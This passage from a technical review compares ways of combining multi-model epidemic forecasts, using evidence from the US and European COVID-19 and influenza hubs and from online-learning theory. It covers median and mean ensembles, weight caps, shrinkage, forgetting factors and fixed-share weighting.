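A spike in Ohio's reported deaths, caused by a batch of older deaths, distorted the forecasts of 15 February 2021 and gave the clearest test of these properties. According to Ray and colleagues, about a third of the forecasts submitted that week predicted far more deaths than the state had ever reported. The median ensemble's forecast remained reasonable, because if a third of equally weighted components are far too high, the median falls at the 75th percentile of the rest. The trained ensemble, a weighted mean, gave an unreasonable forecast even though it put only a little weight on the bad components. A component with a weight of 0.02 that forecasts 100 times the true number roughly triples a weighted mean if the other components are accurate.

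In the Hub's first months, the researchers removed outlying forecasts by hand. After they switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, they could include every model that passed a basic format check. Ray and colleagues later found that the equally weighted mean and median scored similarly in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly. The median performed better both on average and in the worst case for most combinations of period and target.

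The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub had a similar experience with an equally weighted mean, which it began using in March 2021. Highly anomalous forecasts made the ensemble's uncertainty extremely wide, so the hub changed to the median on 26 July. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) retrospectively compared four methods over 52 weeks and 32 countries in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. The weighted versions weighted each component in proportion to the inverse of its relative WIS. The table shows interval scores divided by those of a baseline that repeats the last value.

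| Method | Cases, 1 week ahead | Cases, 4 weeks ahead | Deaths, 1 week ahead | Deaths, 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.84 |
| Weighted mean | 0.63 | 1.07 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Equally weighted median | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Weighted median | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The simple average was slightly better for cases one week ahead, where forecasts have little time to go wrong. For deaths at that horizon it was much worse than the baseline, and weighting by past scores closed most of the gap. Weighting did not improve the median at any horizon, for cases or deaths. This suggests that the weights mainly helped by reducing the influence of outliers, which the median already did.

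The median has no clear advantage when few components fail badly. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, compared a median, a mean and an inverse-WIS weighted mean over ten weeks in late 2020 and found no consistent ranking. For cases one week ahead, the median had the better average WIS in Germany (8,094 against 10,677 for the mean), while the mean did better in Poland (8,320 against 8,862). For deaths two weeks ahead, the mean was better in Germany and the median in Poland. The organisers had left out some implausible submissions beforehand, but including them afterwards changed the results only slightly. Ten weeks in two countries is a short test, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

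The German-Polish study also found that a median ensemble's quantiles can bunch together when it has only a few components and they disagree, a defect that does not show up in average scores. In the forecast of Polish cases issued on 2 November 2020, the 25 percent quantile and the median were almost identical one week ahead, as were the median and the 75 percent quantile two weeks ahead. The forecast thus put a quarter of its probability into a very short interval at each horizon. The mean ensemble gave a smoother and more realistic distribution.

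The median also costs accuracy in quiet times. Grimbeck (2026), in *Infectious disease forecasting using multi-model ensembles*, a master's thesis, derives the expected squared error of both methods when the components' own errors are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$. Apart from bias and the uncertainty that all components share, the error variance is $\sigma^2/N$ for the mean and about $\pi\sigma^2/2N$ for the median, or 57 percent more. If a share $\alpha$ of the components have errors $\kappa$ times as large as the others, the mean's variance becomes

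$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[(1-\alpha) + \alpha\kappa^2\right],$$

while the median's hardly changes. By these formulas, with one bad component in ten, the median is better as soon as that component's typical error is more than about 2.6 times that of the others.

The median loses even less accuracy relative to the mean when the components' errors are correlated. With ten components whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same formulas give a variance of 0.55$\sigma^2$ for the mean and 0.58$\sigma^2$ for the median. The median's variance is only about 5 percent higher because neither method can average away the error that the components share. Since epidemic models usually have correlated errors, the increase in variance from using the median is probably closer to 5 percent than to 57 percent in practice.

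Grimbeck tested these ideas with 15 models on simulated hospital admissions. Across 324 scenarios with Swedish demographics, the equally weighted median had the best average rank of the five ensembles. The best single model had the same average rank and similar errors up to about the 73rd percentile, but its worst errors were much larger. In 96 scenarios for Norway, this advantage disappeared, and a regression-weighted ensemble ranked slightly ahead of the median. The models produced point forecasts instead of quantiles, and simulated epidemics lack the reporting errors that caused problems in Ohio.

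### Weight caps

A weighted median protects against a single failure only if no component holds half the weight or more, which a cap below 0.5 guarantees. With $N$ components, the cap must be at least $1/N$, or the weights cannot add up to 1. A cap of 0.3 prevents one component from controlling the median, but two components that each hold 0.3 can still control it if they fail in the same direction. For example, suppose three working components forecast 100, 105 and 110 and share 0.4 of the weight, while two failed components forecast 900 and 1,000 and hold 0.3 each. The cumulative weight, counted from the lowest forecast, passes one half at 900, so the median is 900. The table shows how much protection different caps give when the failing component is at its cap and forecasts too high.

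| Cap | Share of the component's error that reaches the weighted mean | Position of the weighted median among the sound forecasts | Failing components needed to hold more than half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 56th percentile | 6 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 63rd percentile | 3 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 71st percentile | 2 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 83rd percentile | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Highest sound forecast | 2 |
| None | Up to 100% | No protection | 1 |

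Capping a component's weight does not limit the harm it can do to a weighted mean, because a component capped at 30 percent still adds 30 percent of its error, however large that error is. Capped mean ensembles did very badly in the 2022–23 influenza season. Rescaling the weights when some forecasts are missing can also push a component above its cap.

The way a combiner enforces the cap affects the other components' weights. Suppose the best of ten components has a relative WIS of 0.4, the next 0.8 and the remaining eight 1.2. Under the Hub's exponential rule with $\theta$ at 4, the best component gets a weight of 0.65 and the second-best 0.13. One way to enforce a cap of 0.3 is to cut the best component's weight to 0.3 and share out the excess in proportion to the other weights. This raises the second-best to 0.27, so the top two together hold 0.57 and can still control the median.

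The Hub instead allowed only values of $\theta$ that kept the largest weight under the limit. In this example, that lowers $\theta$ to about 1.8, which makes the weights more equal. The leader gets 0.3, the runner-up 0.14 and each of the others about 0.07. The top two together hold 0.44, too little to control the median, so this version also protects against some cases where two models fail at once. However, the runner-up's better record counts for less.

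In January 2022, Ray and colleagues tested how tight the cap should be by recalculating the weighted median ensemble for every past forecast date up to 3 January. They used the ten best components and a 12-week window, as before, and compared limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0. A limit of 1.0 gives the original, uncapped ensemble, while 0.1 forces equal weights on the ten components.

For cases, capping the weights greatly improved average WIS, and limits near 0.2 or 0.3 worked best. The limit made almost no difference on most forecast dates. The gains came in a few short periods near the local peaks of epidemic waves, when a model that had forecast the rise well, like Karlen-pypm in the Delta wave, held too much weight. For deaths, limits of 0.3 or higher changed little, because the trained ensemble rarely gave any model a large weight. A limit of 0.1 did not improve forecasts of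 either target, which suggests that the weights contained some useful information.

Tighter limits slightly reduced the share of outcomes that fell inside the 95 percent prediction intervals, for both cases and deaths. The researchers don't explain why, but for cases it may be because a cap would have limited the weight of LNQ-ens1, whose intervals had contained the outcome unusually often. Based on these results, the Hub adopted its limit of 0.3.

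The evidence for that figure is weaker than the size of the improvement suggests. Ray and colleagues chose the idea after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent, then compared six limits on the same data, so the best limit probably looks better than it would in a new wave. They warn that this was not a prospective evaluation. The experiment also covers only a few major waves, and the gains came from a handful of dates, so one unusual wave could have decided whether 0.2 or 0.4 performed better. The arithmetic supports a limit below one half regardless of the data, but the choice between 0.2 and 0.3 rests on this one retrospective test.

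A combiner cannot choose a cap by how well it fits the training data. Zou and colleagues point out that restricting the allowed weights can never improve the fit when the weights are chosen to minimise past error. A cap is such a restriction, so a tighter cap can never fit the training data better than a looser one. The combiner has to compare caps on later forecasts that were not used to set the weights, as the Hub did in its experiment.

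A cap reduces accuracy only slightly in quiet times unless one component is far better than the rest. With ten unbiased components whose errors are uncorrelated, the leader's best weight exceeds a cap of 0.3 only if each of the others has more than about 3.9 times the leader's error variance. If each has 9 times the leader's variance, the leader's best weight is 0.5, and the weighted mean has 0.50 times the leader's error variance. The cap raises this to 0.58 times, and equal weights raise it to 0.82 times.

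If the leader occasionally fails by ten times its usual error, the added squared error, in the same units, is 25 at a weight of 0.5, 9 at 0.3 and 1 at 0.1. A cap of 0.3 lowers the average squared error if such failures affect more than one forecast in 200. If they affect more than about one in 33, equal weights are better still. Correlated errors change these figures and often favor more concentrated weights. The Hub's hindsight weights for cases were also concentrated, so a cap of 0.3 would sometimes have given a component too little weight.

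### Shrinking weights and trimming forecasts

Shrinkage moves every weight part of the way towards equality:

$$w_m^{\text{new}} = (1-s)\,w_m + \frac{s}{N},$$

where $w_m$ is the learned weight, $N$ is the number of components and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the learned weights stay as they are, and at 1 they become equal. Take the last row of the first table, where the component forecasting 1,000 has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each. With $s$ at 0.5, the weights become 0.4 and 0.15. The weighted median drops from 1,000 to 115, but the weighted mean only from 643 to about 465.

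Shrinkage also sets an upper limit, because no weight can exceed $1-s+s/N$. With ten components, guaranteeing a maximum of 0.3 requires $s$ of about 0.78, which removes most of the differences among the learned weights. A cap gives the same guarantee while leaving moderate weights alone. Unlike a cap, shrinkage guarantees every component a weight of at least $s/N$. This helps a good model with a short or unlucky record, but it also means that a broken component never loses all its weight.

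There is a reason to shrink weights even when nothing breaks. Grimbeck shows that if all components have the same bias and the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has the correlation $\rho$, the variance of the weighted mean's error, apart from the uncertainty in the outcome itself, is

$$\sigma^2\Big[(1-\rho)\sum_m w_m^2 + \rho\Big].$$

If the components' errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the combined forecast is smallest when the weights are equal. The weights of 0.6 and 0.1 in the example give a variance of 0.40$\sigma^2$, against 0.20$\sigma^2$ for equal weights. Shrinking them halfway towards equal weights gives 0.25$\sigma^2$, which removes three quarters of the excess. If some components really are more accurate, equal weights are no longer best, and shrinking too far reduces accuracy. The best $s$ depends on how reliable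 the differences in past performance are, and as with a cap, it can't be determined from the training data.

A trimmed mean limits the forecasts instead of the weights, by dropping a fixed number of the highest and lowest forecasts and averaging the rest. Dropping one from each end of 100, 105, 110, 115 and 1,000 leaves 105, 110 and 115, with a mean of 110. Unlike the Hub's selection of the ten best components, trimming needs no past scores, so it works for new models with no record. For quantile forecasts, the combiner can trim each level separately and may drop different components at each.

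Trimming, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. Averaging several forecasts makes it lose less accuracy than the median in quiet times, but it can handle only as many bad forecasts on one side as it drops there. If two of five components fail and the forecasts are 100, 105, 110, 1,000 and 1,000, trimming one from each end gives 405, while the median is still 110. In Ohio, where a third of the forecasts were too high, trimming would have had to drop at least a third from each end. Sherratt and colleagues did not test trimming in their European comparison and left it to future work.

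### When the outlying component is right

All these limits reduce the influence of an outlying forecast, whether it is wrong or right. Suppose the forecasts are again 100, 105, 110, 115 and 1,000 with equal weights, but this time 1,000 patients arrive. The mean of 286 is 714 too low, and the median of 110 is 890 too low. The trimmed mean is also 110. If weights were capped at 0.3, the component that forecast 1,000 had that maximum weight and the other four shared the rest equally, the weighted mean would rise to 375, but the weighted median would still be 110.

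An equally weighted median could not have captured the growth in COVID-19 cases at the start of each new wave, because at most two of the Hub's forecasters predicted it. Ray and colleagues found that median ensembles generally gave lower forecasts than mean ensembles. For cases, which the ensembles already tended to underpredict, this made the median's stated probabilities less reliable. More forecasters captured the periods of growth in deaths, so using a median was less of a disadvantage there.

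The median's better average scores show that outlying forecasts did more harm than good over many weeks, but a hospital that would suffer far more from a missed surge than from a false alarm might still prefer a method that responds to a lone high forecast. It could look at the separate component forecasts or at a linear pool. If one of five equally weighted components forecasts about 1,000 patients, a linear pool gives that outcome a 20 percent chance, while a median taken at each quantile level can leave it out entirely. Ray and colleagues note that extreme forecasts would affect a linear pool too, so it would probably need some way of screening them out.

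## Giving recent errors more weight

Caps and medians limit the harm a failed component does while it still has weight. A combiner can also take that weight away sooner by basing weights mostly on recent errors.

### Rolling windows and forgetting factors

A rolling window averages the losses of the last $n$ periods and ignores everything older. The Hub's 12-week training window is an example. A forgetting factor $\lambda$, a number below 1, keeps the whole record but lets it fade. Each period the combiner updates a component's average loss $S$ with the newest loss $\ell_t$:

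$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_t .$$

A loss from $i$ periods ago then counts $\lambda^i$ times as much as the newest one. The usual measure of effective memory is $1/(1-\lambda)$, so a factor of 0.9 has a memory of about ten periods. This is only a rule of thumb, since a loss from ten periods ago still counts 35 percent as much as the newest. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) nevertheless treats observations older than the effective memory as effectively forgotten.

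In the earlier example, component A had an average loss of 0.5, against 1.0 for B and C, before it failed and its loss rose to 3 per forecast. With a four-week window, the first scored failure raises A's average loss to (3 × 0.5 + 3) / 4 = 1.125 and cuts its weight from 0.79 to 0.23.

However, one unlucky week has the same effect. If A's next forecasts are as good as ever, the four-week window keeps its weight at 0.23 until the bad week drops out, then the weight jumps back to 0.79. A forgetting factor of 0.75, which has the same effective memory, also cuts the weight to 0.23, but the weight then recovers gradually, to 0.36, 0.48, 0.56 and 0.63 over the next four weeks.

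With a forgetting factor $\lambda$ and a long record, model A falls below equal weight after the smallest number of failures $k$ for which $\lambda^k < 1 - g/\Delta$, where $g$ is A's former advantage and $\Delta$ is the jump in its loss. Here $g = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 2.5$, so $\lambda^k$ must fall below 0.8.

| Memory | A's weight after one bad week | Failures before A falls below equal weight | Week reached, four-week-ahead forecasts |
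|---|---|---|---|
| 4-week window | 0.23 | 1 | 4 |
| Factor 0.75 | 0.23 | 1 | 4 |
| 12-week window | 0.62 | 3 | 6 |
| Factor 0.9 | 0.58 | 3 | 6 |
| Factor 0.95 | 0.69 | 5 | 8 |
| 40-week window | 0.74 | 9 | 12 |
| Factor 0.99 | 0.77 | 23 | 26 |

### Old evidence against scarce evidence

Old scores bias the weights towards how the components used to perform, but there are few recent scores, so weights based on them alone vary by chance.

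When the window is short, chance errors can make estimated weights worse than equal weights. In the earlier example of two forecasts with uncorrelated errors and variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weights gave a combined variance of 0.600 and equal weights gave 0.625. If the combiner instead weights each forecast by the inverse of its average squared error over the window, and the errors are normal and independent over time, the combined variance is about 0.721 with four scored forecasts and 0.645 with 12, both worse than equal weights, and 0.614 with 40.

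If the two forecasters swap accuracy, a combiner that keeps the old weights, with 0.6 on what is now the worse forecast, gets a variance of 0.700. A four-forecast window containing only new scores does slightly worse, at 0.721. If instead the first forecaster's typical error becomes five times as large, the old weights give a variance of about 9.2, the simple average 6.6 and the four-forecast window 1.7. A short window therefore helps when a component fails badly but does worse than the old weights when the components only swap ranks.

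How often things break matters too. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, analysed forecasts of a quantity whose level jumps at random times. Their subject was estimating a forecasting model, not combination weights, but a combiner tracking a component's true average loss through noisy weekly scores faces much the same problem. The level jumps with probability $p$ each period, the jumps have variance $\sigma_u^2$ and each observation has noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The expected squared error of a forecast that averages the last $m$ observations is

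$$\left(\frac{(m-1)(2m-1)}{6m}+1\right)p\,\sigma_u^2+\frac{m+1}{m}\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2 .$$

The first term grows with the window because the average includes more old levels, and the second shrinks because the noise averages out. If a typical jump is as large as the noise and one arrives every 25 periods on average, the best window is about nine observations, and its error is 1.25 times the noise variance. A window of 12 is almost as good at 1.26, while a window of 4 gives 1.33 and one of 40 gives 1.58. If jumps are ten times rarer, the best window is about 27 observations.

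Eklund and colleagues find in theory that exponential weighting beats a rolling window when jumps are random, but their comparison lets the window grow while the rate of forgetting stays fixed. When both are tuned to the example above, exponential weighting with a factor of about 0.82 has an error of 1.22, only slightly below the best window's 1.25. For breaks at fixed dates, Eklund and colleagues find no clear ranking.

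### Dynamic model averaging

Bayesian statisticians use the probability that a model is the correct one as its weight. The standard version assumes that the same model is correct throughout, so old evidence never fades. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, let the correct model change over time. Before each new outcome, their method flattens the probabilities $\pi_k$ of the $K$ models:

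$$\pi_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{\pi_k^{\alpha}+c}{\sum_{j}\left(\pi_j^{\alpha}+c\right)} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is a forgetting factor slightly below 1, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents an unusual observation from reducing a model's probability to zero. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.89 and 0.11. Once the outcome is known, the method multiplies each model's probability by the density that model had forecast for it, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

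If $c$ is zero, the log ratio of two models' probabilities is the sum of the evidence from each period, with evidence from $i$ periods ago multiplied by $\alpha^i$. This is the Hub's exponential rule with a forgetting factor instead of the window, $\theta$ fixed at 1, and the negative log density as the loss.

The choice of loss changes how fast the weights react. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1, a miss of 5 lowers the log density by 12.5 points compared with a direct hit. When $\alpha$ is 0.99, the effective memory is 100 periods, and a steady lead of 0.1 points a period adds up to only 10 points. A single bad miss can therefore erase a long-standing lead. Absolute error, and hence the WIS, penalises large misses much less steeply.

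Raftery and colleagues tested the method on the thickness of a metal strip leaving a rolling mill, using 19,058 samples from one strip and a factor of 0.99. During the unstable start, averaging 17 models gave a mean squared error of 68.9, compared with 77.5 for the best of the three models already in use. Afterwards the two errors were nearly equal, at 20.6 and 20.7. The results hardly changed for factors between 0.97 and 0.995. However, a mill produces thousands of scores within minutes, whereas a weekly influenza forecast produces about 30 in a season.

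Koop and Korobilis (2011), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, used similar factors on far scarcer data. They forecast quarterly US inflation from 1960 to 2008 with models that used different subsets of 14 predictors. They considered 0.95 to 0.99 a reasonable range for the factor on a model's coefficients and treated the factor on the model probabilities similarly. On quarterly data, an observation from five years ago keeps about 80 percent of its weight at 0.99 and about 35 percent at 0.95. The method beat most of the alternatives, often by a wide margin, because the best predictors changed over the decades. But giving old data this much weight suits gradual change better than a component that breaks within weeks. In A's case, a factor of 0.95 would take five scored failures, which is more than a year of quarterly forecasts.

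Forecasters can also estimate the factor from the data. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) tunes it for each model to minimise the expected squared error one step ahead. Berrisch and Ziel (2021), in *CRPS Learning*, try a grid of values at each step and keep the one with the lowest cumulative loss so far. In their simulation, where the best weights for two forecasters drifted slowly, forgetting lowered the average loss by less than 1 percent, from 0.2953 to 0.2930 for the better version of their method. The loss was the continuous ranked probability score, which the WIS approximates.

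When the forgetting factor is tuned on cumulative loss, a long quiet stretch will usually leave it close to 1, so the combiner enters a break with the slowest memory on the grid. Running several memory lengths side by side avoids committing to one, as *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) does with five filters of different speeds. Berrisch and Ziel warn that exponential forgetting gives up the long-run theoretical guarantees of the weighting rules they study. Discounting old evidence at a slower, polynomial rate can preserve those guarantees.

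### Simulations with breaks

Qian and colleagues simulated 150 observations of a series whose dynamics changed abruptly twice. The series depended on its last four values for the first 50 observations, its last two for the next 50, and only its last one for the final 50. The components were six autoregressions, which forecast a series from its own past values, using between one and six of them. The researchers tested three weighting methods. The first weights each component by the inverse of its error variance. The second, AFTER, lowers a component's weight exponentially with its squared errors. The third regresses the outcomes on the components' forecasts. The table shows each method's average squared error over the last 100 observations, divided by that of the simple average.

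| Evidence for the weights | Inverse variance | AFTER | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1.005 | 1.047 | 1.026 |
| Last 40 observations | 0.992 | 0.991 | 1.060 |
| Last 20 observations | 0.980 | 0.952 | 1.64 |

With the full history, all three methods did worse than the simple average. Shorter windows helped only the first two. The regression's 1.64 is very uncertain because its standard error is 0.42. The best gain, just under 5 percent, came from the shortest window tested, so an even shorter one might have done better or worse. The breaks changed the series itself and affected every component, so the simulation only indirectly tests what happens when one component fails.

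Shortening the window does little if old errors still affect the weights by another route. In *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, Zhao (2015) redrew each forecaster's error variance three times in 300 periods. With five forecasters, the inverse-variance method had 0.93 times the simple average's squared error with a 24-period window and 0.95 times with a 60-period window. For AFTER, the ratios were about 2.07 and 2.06. In Zhao's version of AFTER, the window affected only the variance estimates. Each new weight started from the previous one, so it still depended on the whole error history. Qian and colleagues estimated their weights from only the last 20 or 40 observations, which probably explains why AFTER gained so much more in their test. Berrisch and Ziel argue more generally that forgetting should apply to every running total an algorithm keeps.

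Zhao recommends resetting such weights to equal values from time to time, or after an apparent break. Zhao tested this on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economic forecasts, using a five-year window, a reset every five years and averaging within five groups of forecasters. The weighted methods then often beat the simple average, whereas an earlier study of the same survey had found only modest gains. Because Zhao made all three changes at once, the gain can't be credited to shorter memory alone. Without the grouping, the squared error was 9.1 percent higher on average.

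### Window length in three influenza seasons

Frutos and colleagues compared window lengths on US influenza admissions. They built a mean and a median ensemble for each one, using the Hub's exponential rule with the 0.3 cap and re-estimating $\theta$ over the same window as the weights. The table gives the relative WIS against the untrained median.

| Ensemble | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
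|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

No window length was best in every season. The national results for 2024–25, a season with several peaks, closely follow the theory, with both the mean and the median getting steadily worse as the window lengthened. In 2023–24, the six-week median was the best national ensemble. In 2022–23, the choice between a mean and a median mattered far more than the window length, and all three national means scored worse than a baseline that carries the last value forward and had a relative WIS of 1.43.

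The state results favour short windows more than the national results do. Both two-week ensembles beat the untrained median for the states in all three seasons, by 2 to 13 percent, though by only 2 to 4 percent in the last two. One likely reason for the difference is that the states provide more evidence, since two weeks of forecasts at four horizons give a component at most eight national scores but up to eight for every state. The whole comparison covers only 58 weeks.

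Frutos and colleagues included a component only if it had submitted a forecast in every week of the training window, so a shorter window also lets a team that misses a week return sooner. They still suggest that the untrained median may be the better choice until some trained ensemble wins more consistently. They also want to see tests of an alternative that starts from equal weights and adjusts them gradually as evidence accumulates over a season.

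### Errors made before the first score

Shortening the window cannot reduce A's weight before its first bad forecast is scored. With the 12-week window and four-week-ahead forecasts, A's failure made the weighted mean worse than the simple average by a total of 196. About 163 of that came from the four forecasts issued before any of A's failures could be scored. A four-week window removes only the other 33. Even a one-week window, which would cut A's weight almost to zero at the first bad score, would not reduce the 163. For one-week-ahead forecasts, a shorter window likewise cannot remove 41 of the 73.

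Raftery and colleagues mention an adjustment for late outcomes but did not use it. If outcomes arrive $d$ periods late, the combiner can raise each model's probability to the power $\alpha^d$ before using it, to allow for changes during the wait. With $\alpha$ at 0.9 and a four-week delay, this would lower A's starting weight from 0.79 to 0.65 and the error of each of those first four forecasts from 81 to 68. It would also lower A's weight in every week when A is still the best component.

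## Sharing weight among components and guaranteeing a minimum performance

Forgetting old errors makes a combination react sooner, but the best memory length depends on how often components fail, which nobody knows in advance. Online learning theorists have therefore looked for weighting rules whose performance they can bound whatever happens. They call the problem prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" is any source of forecasts, here a component. In each round the combiner sees the components' forecasts, chooses the weights, learns the outcome and incurs a loss. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, emphasise that the theory makes no assumptions about the data, so outcomes need not follow any probability law and the best component can become the worst from one round to the next.

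Under such weak assumptions, no combination method can guarantee a small loss, because all the components may be wrong at once. The theory instead bounds the regret, which is usually the combination's excess loss over the best single component in hindsight.

### The exponential-weights bound

The basic rule multiplies each component's weight by a factor that shrinks with its latest loss, then rescales:

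$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{j,t}}} .$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is component $i$'s loss in round $t$, and the learning rate $\eta$ determines how strongly the weights react. If the weights start equal, each one is proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the component's total loss so far. This is the Hub's exponential rule with the total loss since the start instead of a 12-week average.

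For $N$ components, $T$ rounds and a convex loss between 0 and $M$, Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, give the standard bound

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta M^2 T}{8} .$$

The proof tracks the sum of the terms $e^{-\eta L_i}$, which starts at $N$. In each round the logarithm of this sum falls by at least $\eta$ times the combination's loss, minus a correction of at most $\eta^2M^2/8$. The sum is always at least the best component's term, so the combination's total loss cannot rise far above that component's. The bound applies to the weighted mean and does not carry over directly to the weighted median.

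The best learning rate is $\sqrt{8\ln N/T}/M$, which makes the bound $M\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. With ten components, a year of weekly forecasts and losses between 0 and 1, the regret is at most 7.7, or 0.15 a week. Over ten years it is at most 24.5, or 0.05 a week. The weekly bound shrinks towards zero as the number of weeks grows, so in the long run the combination does about as well as the best component.

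Choosing this learning rate requires knowing both the number of rounds and the largest possible loss. That loss is hard to know in advance in an epidemic, where a surge can produce errors many times larger than any on record. Pfitzner and colleagues used a learning rate that adapts to the losses seen so far, which makes the bound less than twice as large.

### Slow recovery after a long calm

Suppose component A beats component B by 0.5 a week for 40 weeks, then breaks and loses to B by 2 a week. When A breaks, its lead is 20, and with a learning rate of 1, B's weight is about two in a billion. Each bad week reduces the lead by 2, so the weights are level only after 10 weeks. A different learning rate would not change this wait, because it scales the whole lead. If A had led for 80 weeks before breaking, the wait would double.

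After week 50 the two components have the same total loss, and the combination's total is only about 0.5 higher than either. Measured over the whole period, its regret is tiny. Over the last ten weeks alone, however, it lost about 19.7 to B. (These figures, like those below, take the combination's loss to be the weighted average of the components' losses.)

A bound on regret over a whole period permits a bad month like this for two reasons. First, it limits only the total, so all the regret can fall in one stretch. The year's bound of 7.7 would allow seven consecutive weeks in which the combination has the worst possible loss and the best component has none. Second, regret is measured against the best component over the year, which may be the one that has just failed. In that case, matching its losses adds nothing to the regret.

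This happened when Pfitzner and colleagues combined 11 temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations, using exponential weights and three related rules, including MLpol, which electricity forecasters also use. Averaged over stations and lead times, all four rules had a root mean squared error of 1.24 to 1.25°C, compared with 1.37°C for the best single component for each station and lead time and 1.41°C for the simple average. But for about ten days one December, nearly every forecast made two days ahead for Chamonix, in the Alps, was too warm. Only two components, the 10 and 30 percent quantiles of a corrected ensemble, stayed close to the observed temperatures. Both had performed poorly on average, and all four rules kept their weights near zero throughout.

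A sliding window of 500 days did not fix this, since ten days of good forecasts could not offset the bad ones still in the window. Shorter windows let the weights change faster but raised the average error. Even with a 60-day window, the length Météo-France uses operationally, the combination beat the best single component.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm, published in 1998, adds one step to exponential weights. After each update, every component gives up a fraction $s$ of its weight, and the combiner divides the proceeds equally among all $N$ components:

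$$w_{i,t+1} = (1-s)\,v_{i,t+1} + \frac{s}{N},$$

where $v_{i,t+1}$ is the weight after the exponential update. The formula is the same as for shrinkage to equal weights, but the next update starts from the shared weights, so the evidence against a component cannot pile up without limit. Shrinking the final weights by 5 percent would still leave A in control for 10 weeks in the example. Fixed share is also the special case of Raftery and colleagues' dynamic model averaging that keeps the small constant $c$ and sets the forgetting factor to 1.

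With a 5 percent share and a learning rate of 1, A's weight settles at 0.94 during the calm period. Two bad weeks then bring it well below one half. The table shows A's weight as the failures accumulate.

| A's failures scored | Exponential weights | Fixed share, 5% | Fixed share, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
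| 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The length of the calm period before a failure no longer matters much, because no component's weight can fall below $s/N$. A good component regains as much weight as a failed one after at most about $\ln(N/s)/(\eta\Delta)$ bad scores, where $\Delta$ is the weekly gap between their losses. In this example, with ten components and a 5 percent share, that is three weeks.

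Over the first ten weeks of the failure, the 5 percent version's total loss exceeds B's by about 4.1, compared with 19.7 for exponential weights. In calm weeks, B's weight of 0.06 adds 0.03 a week to the combination's loss. Over the 40 good weeks, the combination's total loss exceeds A's by 1.9, compared with 0.8 for exponential weights. A 1 percent share cuts the extra loss in calm weeks to 0.006 a week but takes one week longer to demote A.

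The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of fixed share, since few combiners give full weight to 40 weeks of past scores. With the same learning rate, a rolling total of the last 12 weeks would put A behind B at the third failure, with almost no loss of accuracy in the stable period. Fixed share also overreacts to noise. After a single week of bad luck, A's weight drops from 0.94 to 0.67 and takes several weeks to recover. Fixed share still can't respond to a failure until the first failed forecast is scored, so with four-week-ahead forecasts, A would lose its lead in week 5 instead of week 2.

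A suitable learning rate depends on the units of the loss. If the components' losses typically differ by 500 cases a week, a rate of 1 would give nearly all the weight to whichever component did best last week. Dividing the losses by a baseline's loss, as relative WIS does, reduces this problem.

### Bounds against a changing best component

Because fixed share can change its mind quickly, theorists can compare it with something harder to match, namely the best sequence of components that switches at most $S$ times. For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a general result that reduces in this case to

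$$\text{regret} \le \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln N + S\ln\frac{N}{s} + (T-1-S)\ln\frac{1}{1-s}\right] + \frac{\eta T}{8} .$$

The term $\ln N$ accounts for finding the first good component. Each switch adds $\ln(N/s)$, and each week without a switch adds a small amount for sharing weight needlessly. With ten components, 52 weeks and two switches, the best share $s$ is about 4 percent, and the bound is 20 when the learning rate is also at its best value. Exponential weights have no comparable guarantee, because their extra loss from a single switch can grow in proportion to the length of the calm period before it.

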